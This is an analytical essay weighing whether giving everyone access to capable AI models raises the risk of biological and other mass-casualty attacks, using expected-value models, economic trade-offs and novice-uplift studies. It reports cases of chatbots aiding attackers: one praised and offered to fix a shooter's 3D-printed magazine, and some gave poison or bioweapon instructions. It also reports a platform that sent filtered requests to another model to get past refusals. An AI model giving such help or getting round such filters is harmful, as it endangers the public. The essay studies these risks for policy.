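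A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on the correlation. Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 have the skill to start an epidemic. One in a million of the skilled people would want to, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The expected number of people with both motive and ability is then 0.001. If a model gives everyone the skill, that number rises 100,000-fold, to about 100. If there were no correlation, and one in 100,000 of the skilled people also wanted an epidemic, the number would start at 0.01 and still rise 10,000-fold. So the argument would hold even if Amodei were wrong about the character of virologists, because most of the increase comes from the number of people who gain the ability.

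Amodei thinks the best objection is that people able to carry out an attack might still choose not to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, may take months of patient work, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He adds that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology caused the change. This is only partly reassuring, because a method that nobody uses for years can catch on after somebody tries it. Bostrom expects the same would happen if nuclear weapons were easy to make, because everyone would have the idea in mind after the first explosion.

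Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September are patient, and even a very rare motive only has to arise once. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions. He doesn't estimate how many people have the motive, so readers can't check that judgement from his essay.

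### Destroying and creating

A few malicious people can outweigh everyone else only if destroying something is much easier than creating or protecting it. In most of life, they can't undo what everyone else achieves. A burglar might rob a hundred houses in a year, while builders put up thousands.

Someone who wants to cause destruction needs to succeed only once, as Miotti said of attackers. A defender of wide access could answer that a vaccine also has to be invented only once. But the vaccine then has to reach people who agree to take it, while a virus spreads without anyone's agreement. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of smallpox was in 1977.

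A contagious agent also spreads on its own, carried by the people it infects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says this distinguishes biological agents from other weapons of mass destruction, because a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. Someone with a home-made nuclear bomb would need another one for each additional city, and Bostrom thinks that getting hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities unnoticed would be very hard even if each bomb was easy to make. Useful software and other good things can also spread on their own, but mostly among people who want them.

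Amodei uses this difference to explain why he fears powerful actors seizing power but small ones causing destruction. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. But even a weak person can cause destruction with an attack that is much harder to stop than to start. Zuckerberg's reassurance that defenders will have more computing power therefore applies better to a struggle for power than to an epidemic that is already spreading.

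The loss may also be irreversible. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known living things. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so mirror bacteria could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. Scientists who warned of this in 2024 thought researchers could plausibly create such bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei says an AI far more capable than those of January 2026 might make this possible sooner, but he stresses that it is very uncertain whether mirror bacteria can be created and what they would do.

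Most of the disasters in this debate fall short of extinction. An attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity would kill more than twice the share of people that the two world wars and the Spanish flu did combined, but about 7 billion people would survive and could presumably rebuild. For such disasters, we still have to compare the harm with the benefits and ask how likely each is.

### A trend that nobody has plotted

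If technology steadily made individuals more destructive, small groups should have become deadlier over the centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version of Bostrom's paper in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), had not yet seen any data series showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

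Hanson's point is a good reply to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which extends its series of ever deadlier weapons to a nuclear winter that harms almost 5 billion people. No individual has ever had the arsenal to cause one. His point is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could cause a sudden jump after centuries of flat data. But we would also expect flat data in a friendly world, so people who say the danger has been growing for centuries need better evidence.

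Sandberg's remark about support teams may explain why the trend hasn't appeared. Weapons became far more powerful, but a lone attacker couldn't recruit the people needed to make and operate them. AI could provide some of those people's knowledge, but perhaps not their physical work.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". For every unlikely disaster that calls for more government, there may be another that more government would cause, and nobody is good at weighing the two. Bostrom's remedies, intensive surveillance and stronger global governance, are an obvious example of this risk, and Bostrom says his paper leaves out most of the case against them. This is a serious reason to be cautious about remedies, but it doesn't make an attack any less likely.

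### Could there be fewer such people?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but thinks it neglects two things that people can change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn makes invention look random. A good car mechanic can find a fault among thousands of parts because he has a map of the car in his head. Ćirković argues that researchers should likewise map which technologies lead to which others, so they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. But such a map would also help anyone looking for a black ball. Nielsen observes that naming a dangerous technology can be almost enough to bring it about, and he thinks early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

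Ćirković also asks how people come to join the apocalyptic residual. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual, so resisting it would reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world. Heavy surveillance might increase that number if it led to tyranny. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and it doesn't obviously apply to Amodei's disturbed loners.

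Even if it worked, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would plausibly reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. One technology might need a thousand, and another might need just one. He treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Suppose, then, that the residual has $R$ members. The probability that $R$ is enough is proportional to $\log R$, so halving the residual reduces the risk by the fraction

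$$\frac{\log 2}{\log R}$$

This is 10 per cent if $R$ is 1,000 and 5 per cent if $R$ is a million. Ćirković thinks even a partial reduction would be valuable because it would provide more time.

Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a dangerous technology, when perhaps only the staff of one type of laboratory can use it. Employers could then screen a few thousand applicants instead of trying to improve human nature. If outsiders could learn to use the technology from an AI model, that period would be shorter.

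### If it were possible, wouldn't it have happened?

No private individual or small group has ever killed millions of people. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found that AI did not yet appear to let such people seriously threaten a society's survival, but cautioned that this might be true only of the technology of the time.

One reply is that people looking back will always find that their species has survived, however high the risk was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom show that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar point about physics experiments in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

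The reply is sound, but only for technology that people have already had. An attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity would have left most people alive to record it, so the absence of one from the history books is real evidence. If past technology had given such an attack an even chance in every decade, the probability of five decades in a row without one would have been only 3 per cent. People can therefore be fairly sure that the technology of those decades wasn't that dangerous.

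Nielsen adds that "it would have happened already" is a better argument about accidents than about deliberate searches. Water molecules have been rearranging themselves for billions of years without producing ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. But random rearrangement has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and someone who understood water deeply could look where a dangerous one was most likely to be. Nielsen doesn't say that there is one. If any field does contain something like it, an AI that helps everyone search would lead someone to find it sooner.

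He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain coated in a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations. If he is right, the inhabitants would be safe until their chemists understood magnesium, and they would have had no warning of the danger even after a million years without a fire.

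## How many would-be mass killers are there, and how does the sum come out?

Amodei's argument depends on how many people would want to cause mass death, which nobody knows. Writing the argument as a multiplication at least shows which guesses matter most.

Suppose $N$ people use a capable model. A share $m$ of them would like to cause mass death, each of those people has a chance $a$ of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a chance $s$ of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

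$$\lambda = N \times m \times a \times s$$

If attacks happen independently and the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

These numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a billion people use the model and one in ten million of them has the motive, which makes 100 people. Each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in any year, so there is about one attempt a year. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of an attack within ten years is 1 per cent. If AI raises the success rate to one in a hundred, the ten-year chance rises to 9.5 per cent.

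If a successful attack kills a million people, the 0.009 attacks a year that AI adds would cause an expected 9,000 deaths a year. To offset them, AI would have to save nine lives a year for every million users, a small fraction of the roughly 7,500 people per million who die each year worldwide. If an attack kills 100 million people, AI would have to save 900 lives a year per million users, or prevent about one death in eight.

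The figure of 9,000 deaths a year is an average. About nine decades in ten would pass without any attack, while the benefits would arrive every year. People who judged wide access by experience would therefore probably call it safe, but a decade without an attack would barely help them tell a 1 per cent risk from a 9.5 per cent one.

### What the ratio leaves out

The number of users drops out of the comparison, because doubling it doubles both the benefits and the expected attacks. The number of lives AI must save per user each year is

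$$b = m \times a \times \Delta s \times D$$

where $\Delta s$ is the increase in the success rate and $D$ is the number of deaths per attack. The optimists' favourite ratio, of good people to bad, enters through $m$. It does matter, since half as many would-be killers means half as much harm. But suppose only one user in a billion has the motive, a hundred times fewer than before, and a successful attack kills a billion people instead of a million. AI would then have to save 90 lives per million users rather than nine, although the good people have become a much larger majority.

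Severity also has a much wider range than the ratio. An attack might kill ten people or a billion, while guesses about the share of murderous people rarely differ by a factor of 100 million. The success rate can also vary a lot, because small improvements multiply along a chain of steps. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* uses seven steps as an example. If they are equally hard, raising the overall success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent means raising the chance at each step from about 37 to 52 per cent. If AI made one step certain and did nothing for the other six, the overall rate would reach only 0.27 per cent. A tenfold increase therefore takes either modest help with every step or a lot of help with several.

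The formula also assumes that attacks don't inspire one another. If methods of killing go in and out of fashion, as Amodei suggests, one success would probably raise $a$ for everybody else with the motive.

### One attack per ten million Europeans

Ordinary terrorism gives a rough idea of how many people attempt political violence. According to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026), European Union countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled. Six people died, and police arrested 486 suspects. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the same rate among a billion people would be 100 attacks a year. In the invented example, there is one attempt at mass killing a year, which implies that one in a hundred of these attackers would try it if he thought he had the means.

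That could easily be too high, since none of the 45 was a major mass-casualty attack. It could also be too low, because the count leaves out many people who kill without a political aim. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, described a growing kind of attack, committed mostly by young people seeking status online, as "violence for the sake of violence". Europol, the EU's police agency, keeps no statistics on such attacks. In Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed three fellow students had written that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting".

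The most capable attackers of recent decades killed few people. Kaczynski's bombs killed three over 17 years. The 2001 anthrax letters, which investigators attributed to Ivins, killed five. Aum Shinrikyo had money, chemists and laboratories, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. Kaczynski mostly chose individual targets, and some of the anthrax letters included advice to take penicillin, so of these three only Aum clearly tried to kill a crowd. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the cult had planned to spread its sarin as an aerosol, which might have killed hundreds or thousands. Instead, its members punctured plastic bags of sarin with umbrella tips. David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, told Transformer that they hadn't worked out where and how to release it.

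Manheim thinks people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. He answers that most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts more weight on terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable and simple methods. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs around a small Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking ran out. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons for years but has never shown a serious ability to use them. The article concludes that the difficulty of making and deploying such weapons largely explains why terrorists use them so rarely.

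Both explanations are meant to reassure, but they have opposite implications for AI. Suppose one attack succeeds per century. That could be because somebody tries every year and 99 out of 100 fail, or because only one person per century tries and he succeeds. If AI makes success ten times as likely, there would be ten successful attacks per century in the first case and still only one in the second. So if biological weapons are rare because they are hard to make, rather than because few people try, making them easier to produce is more dangerous.

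The two worlds are hard to tell apart using the historical record. The Greek news site enikos.gr reports that Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult.

### Trained biologists and everybody else

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, but Transformer notes that biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that people with the skill to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to.

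By a rough calculation, people who earned those doctorates in the 25 years after the anthrax letters have held them for a total of about 3 million person-years. If none of them attempted a biological attack in that time, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one attempt per million people per year. (When something hasn't happened in $n$ trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly $3/n$.) Among a billion people, a rate at that limit would mean about 1,000 attempts a year. So even a perfect record among American biologists is compatible with a rate 1,000 times higher than in the invented example. The relevant sample is also smaller than 3 million person-years, because many of these doctorates are in fields such as ecology that don't teach people how to grow a virus.

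Another problem is that experts may differ from the people AI would newly enable. Amodei's argument that ability and motive tend not to go together is one reason to expect this. Age is another. About a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18, an age at which almost nobody has a doctorate. Someone who is dangerous at 17 may be harmless by 30, so a long education keeps him from having the skill during the years when he might use it. It also surrounds him with teachers and colleagues who may notice that something is wrong. A model available to anyone with a phone would let him gain the skill sooner and without most of those people around him.

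Unlike experts, newcomers also have no laboratory and nobody to show them how to use one, which is reassuring. In the formula, newcomers have a higher $m$ but a lower $s$ than experts, and we can't tell from the historical rate for experts which difference is larger.

### Whether they would bother

The value of $a$ also depends on whether the propensity objection holds. This objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack might lack the patience for it or dislike the weapon. The West Point article's findings support the objection for organised groups. A movement that can kill people with a lorry or a rifle has little reason to spend years on a virus.

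Amodei warns, however, that advances in biology may allow attacks that target people of a particular ancestry. That would weaken one of the main reasons not to use biological weapons, because racist killers usually care a great deal about whom they kill.

His reply that a rare motive has to arise only once is a slight exaggeration. In the invented example, someone tries every year, and most decades still pass without a success. But the objection is also flawed, because it treats both people's patience and the amount of patience required as fixed. The example held $a$ constant while AI raised $s$. A better assistant might raise both, because a project that takes a determined loner six months would put off more people than one that takes six weeks. If impatience protects society today, that protection weakens as models get better at the tedious parts.

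Dislike of the weapon is probably a sturdier protection than impatience. The behaviour of recent attackers who used chatbots supports this, at least weakly.

### Attackers who asked a chatbot

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after shooting himself inside it. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone anonymously. The sheriff called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him warnings along with information already available on the internet. On that account ChatGPT helped him only a little, and his military background had presumably already taught him something about explosives.

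In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, who has pleaded not guilty. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), he had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the previous year. Many expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and the model repeatedly suggested crisis lines. On the morning of the attack he asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT told him. The shooting began about three minutes after his last question.

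The deadliest of the school attacks was in February 2026 at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed her mother, her brother and six people at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated review had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that the company's leaders saw no "credible and imminent" risk and closed her account instead. She had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after police identified her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes months of conversations about firearms, in which the chatbot praised an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed and offered to help when part of it kept failing.

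Her case counts against the idea that disturbed people can't stick to a technical project. She worked on hers for months and, when it went wrong, asked for the kind of help Amodei fears in biology. But she put all that effort into guns, as earlier school shooters had.

Organised groups have used chatbots as well. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, has counted 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The cell's engineer had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. In northeast Nigeria, 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told a researcher how the group had used AI since 2023. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for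 AI Safety to Catch Up* says they used it to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn to jump trenches on motorcycles. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some also said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but its use of AI has stayed conventional.

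It is hard to say how many of these people would be alive if the attackers had had no chatbot. Attackers killed similar numbers of people with guns and car bombs long before 2022. A threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone causes violence, since attackers usually have several motives and influences. Other specialists warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking, and that getting technical answers makes troubled people feel powerful. If they are right, AI raises $m$ and $a$ as well as $s$.

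Even if AI caused all 70 deaths, that would be 0.07 deaths per million among a billion users, over several years. AI could make up for that by catching a few dozen bad prescriptions. The documented attacks were terrible for their victims, but they killed far too few people to settle whether the compensation claim is true, which depends on kinds of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

### What the developers have seen

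AI companies can see what people ask for before they act, which historians of terrorism can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

The investigation of the first case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a military institute was to host the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's models from countries where the company offers no service. The developer had set up the platform to send requests to a competitor's model when Anthropic's model refused them.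 Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. The filters did not stop Opus 5, a stronger model, from drafting an entire grant application in about an hour for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. The last two researchers were redesigning toxins for what they said were largely medical purposes, and the filters let most of that work through by design.

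Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people intended harm. They were working scientists, several of them with state support. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are little evidence of how many disturbed loners want a virus, but they support Amodei's less well-known worry that AI will also help people who already have the skill and the laboratory.

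The most relevant figure for loners comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, as summarised by The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and by CybersecAsia. It found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some received detailed instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, which the law didn't require.

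A few hundred people among a billion is a few per ten million, which is close to the one in ten million in the invented example, though mostly by luck. Some of those users were surely curious, writing a thriller, or testing the safeguards, and someone who wants to poison a spouse doesn't necessarily want to cause an epidemic. On the other hand, the count would miss anyone careful enough to disguise the request or use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Anthropic likewise says that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

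Counting blocked requests would be even less informative. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these blocks by about 85 per cent, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Most of the people the original filter blocked were apparently patients and students.

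### How much danger is growth worth?

The break-even calculation counted only lives. AI may also make people richer, and economists have a way of weighing that against the risk of death. Charles Jones used it in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an article on AI and extinction. The 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the full calculations. Jones considered a superintelligence that kills everyone of its own accord, but much of his reasoning also applies to a lone attacker.

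In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ and brings a chance $\delta$ of ending the human race. Society should carry on as long as

$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is currently about 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another rise in income. $v$ therefore increases, until at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile.

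The result then depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they already are. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. Given today's value of life, that ceiling is only one-sixth above the average American's wellbeing.

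Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society should then keep using AI until $v$ reaches 10. With $\gamma$ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\gamma$ at 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should stop at once for either value of $\gamma$, because $v$ starts at 6 and $2 \times 6$ is more than 10. Jones says he made up the risk figures.

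A second model calculates how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent improvement over ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
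| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off wealth can make people. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of good, so the value of one doesn't shrink relative to the other as people get richer.

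Jones treats a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, because either gives each individual a 10 per cent chance of dying. We can therefore compare the invented attack with the limits in his table. In that example, AI raised the chance of an attack over ten years by 8.5 percentage points. If the attack kills 100 million people, each person's risk of death rises by about 0.1 percentage points, well below all of his limits. If it kills 15 per cent of humanity, the risk rises by 1.3 points, still below them. If it kills everyone, the risk rises by 8.5 points, and no amount of money would justify that if $\gamma$ is 2 or 3.

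This comparison favours wide access too much, for two reasons. The risk wouldn't end after ten years. And growth of 10 per cent is Jones's generous guess about AI as a whole, whereas the dispute over access concerns only the extra growth from letting everyone use the most capable models. If that extra growth were one percentage point, so that the economy grew by 3 per cent a year instead of 2, his formula would give a limit of 1.5 per cent with $\gamma$ at 2 and about 0.7 per cent with $\gamma$ at 3. The figure for the attack that kills 15 per cent of humanity would then be close to the first limit and well over the second. Many people also think that extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over time, since it leaves nobody to recover. Jones acknowledges that this view would make the limits stricter.

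Medicine is the optimists' best hope. Cutting the death rate from 1 per cent to half a per cent would save 5,000 lives a year per million people, more than five times what it would take to offset attacks that kill 100 million. But cures come mostly from laboratories and drug companies, and a developer could give them a model's full biological abilities without giving a billion people the same access. So universal access may be least necessary for medicine, the benefit that best justifies its risk.

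Caring more about the distant future can favour either caution or risk-taking. When Jones gives future people more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with $\gamma$ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. The 91 per cent figure is hard to take seriously as advice, which is a good reason to use models like this to understand the trade-off rather than to settle it.

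Later work has moved from whether to accept the risk to what can be done about it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a society that can pause before deploying AI. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the original calculations. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in cases the first version had missed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from what the United States effectively spent on Covid-19.

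His earlier paper values an American life at about $10 million. By a rough estimate using that value, the extra risk from AI costs each American the equivalent of about $11 a year if the invented attack would kill a million people. If it would kill 100 million, the cost is about $1,100 each, or roughly $370 billion a year for the country.

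## How much does AI help an untrained person towards a biological weapon?

The invented example assumed that AI makes an attempt at mass killing ten times as likely to succeed. Nobody can check that figure directly, because making parts of a biological weapon for the test would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers instead use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with harmless materials. AI helps beginners a great deal with the questions and the plans, but in the largest laboratory trial it made no clear difference to how many finished.

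### Better scores than the experts

SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge virologists gain in the lab. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about one time in 16, and a question with ten right about one time in 1,000.

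About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave it to people from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between using the internet alone and using it with several AI models. They scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it. Recent models working alone score 55 to 61 per cent, and in August 2026 SecureBio found that an unreleased model outscored every expert in its comparison.

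Only ten people took the written tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison slightly favours the novices. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to a little over 17, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues say AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

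Novices with an AI model did half as well as the model alone, which seems odd. Part of the gap arises because the novices mostly used models from the first half of 2025, while the scores of 55 to 61 per cent came from newer ones. But there is also a gap when the models are from the same period. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, and novices with AI scored 25 per cent.

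The most likely explanation is that the novices couldn't tell which answers to believe. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Suppose a model is right half the time and a novice 5 per cent of the time. If the novice replaces a random half of the model's answers with his own, he would score 27.5 per cent on average. That is very close to the real result on the virology test, though nobody has shown that the novices behaved this way.

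Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. That ignorance protects society only while the advice is often bad, because a novice can do well by following the advice of a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

Writing a plan is harder than ticking statements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", a common mistake that confuses odds with probability.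 If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about a third of the AI group did. If half had succeeded, the AI group's figure would be 82 per cent.

Models are less reliable at adapting a protocol to circumstances. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work and asked nine models to make them. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 per cent, and the other eight scored between 34 and 47 per cent.

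### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, tested whether any of this carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

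Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks made up the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic code. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

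Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap in success that large would appear about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers compared several tasks in two ways, so one significant result could be due to chance.

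Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on every step except finishing the DNA assembly. So AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, without helping more people finish.

Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

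### What the trial could have missed

Four people finished in the AI group and five in the internet group, but the trial was too small to prove that AI was useless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they actually got, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

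Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both no help and a doubling, but it makes a fivefold improvement per task unlikely, at least for the models available that summer.

Those models are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on the DNA assembly, in which people first had to choose the right pieces and the right method of joining them. This is desk work that a model ought to be good at. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them completed the task, so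 the obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical laboratory skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, about twice the success rate the original count implied. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have raised the others to 41 per cent. Still, some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

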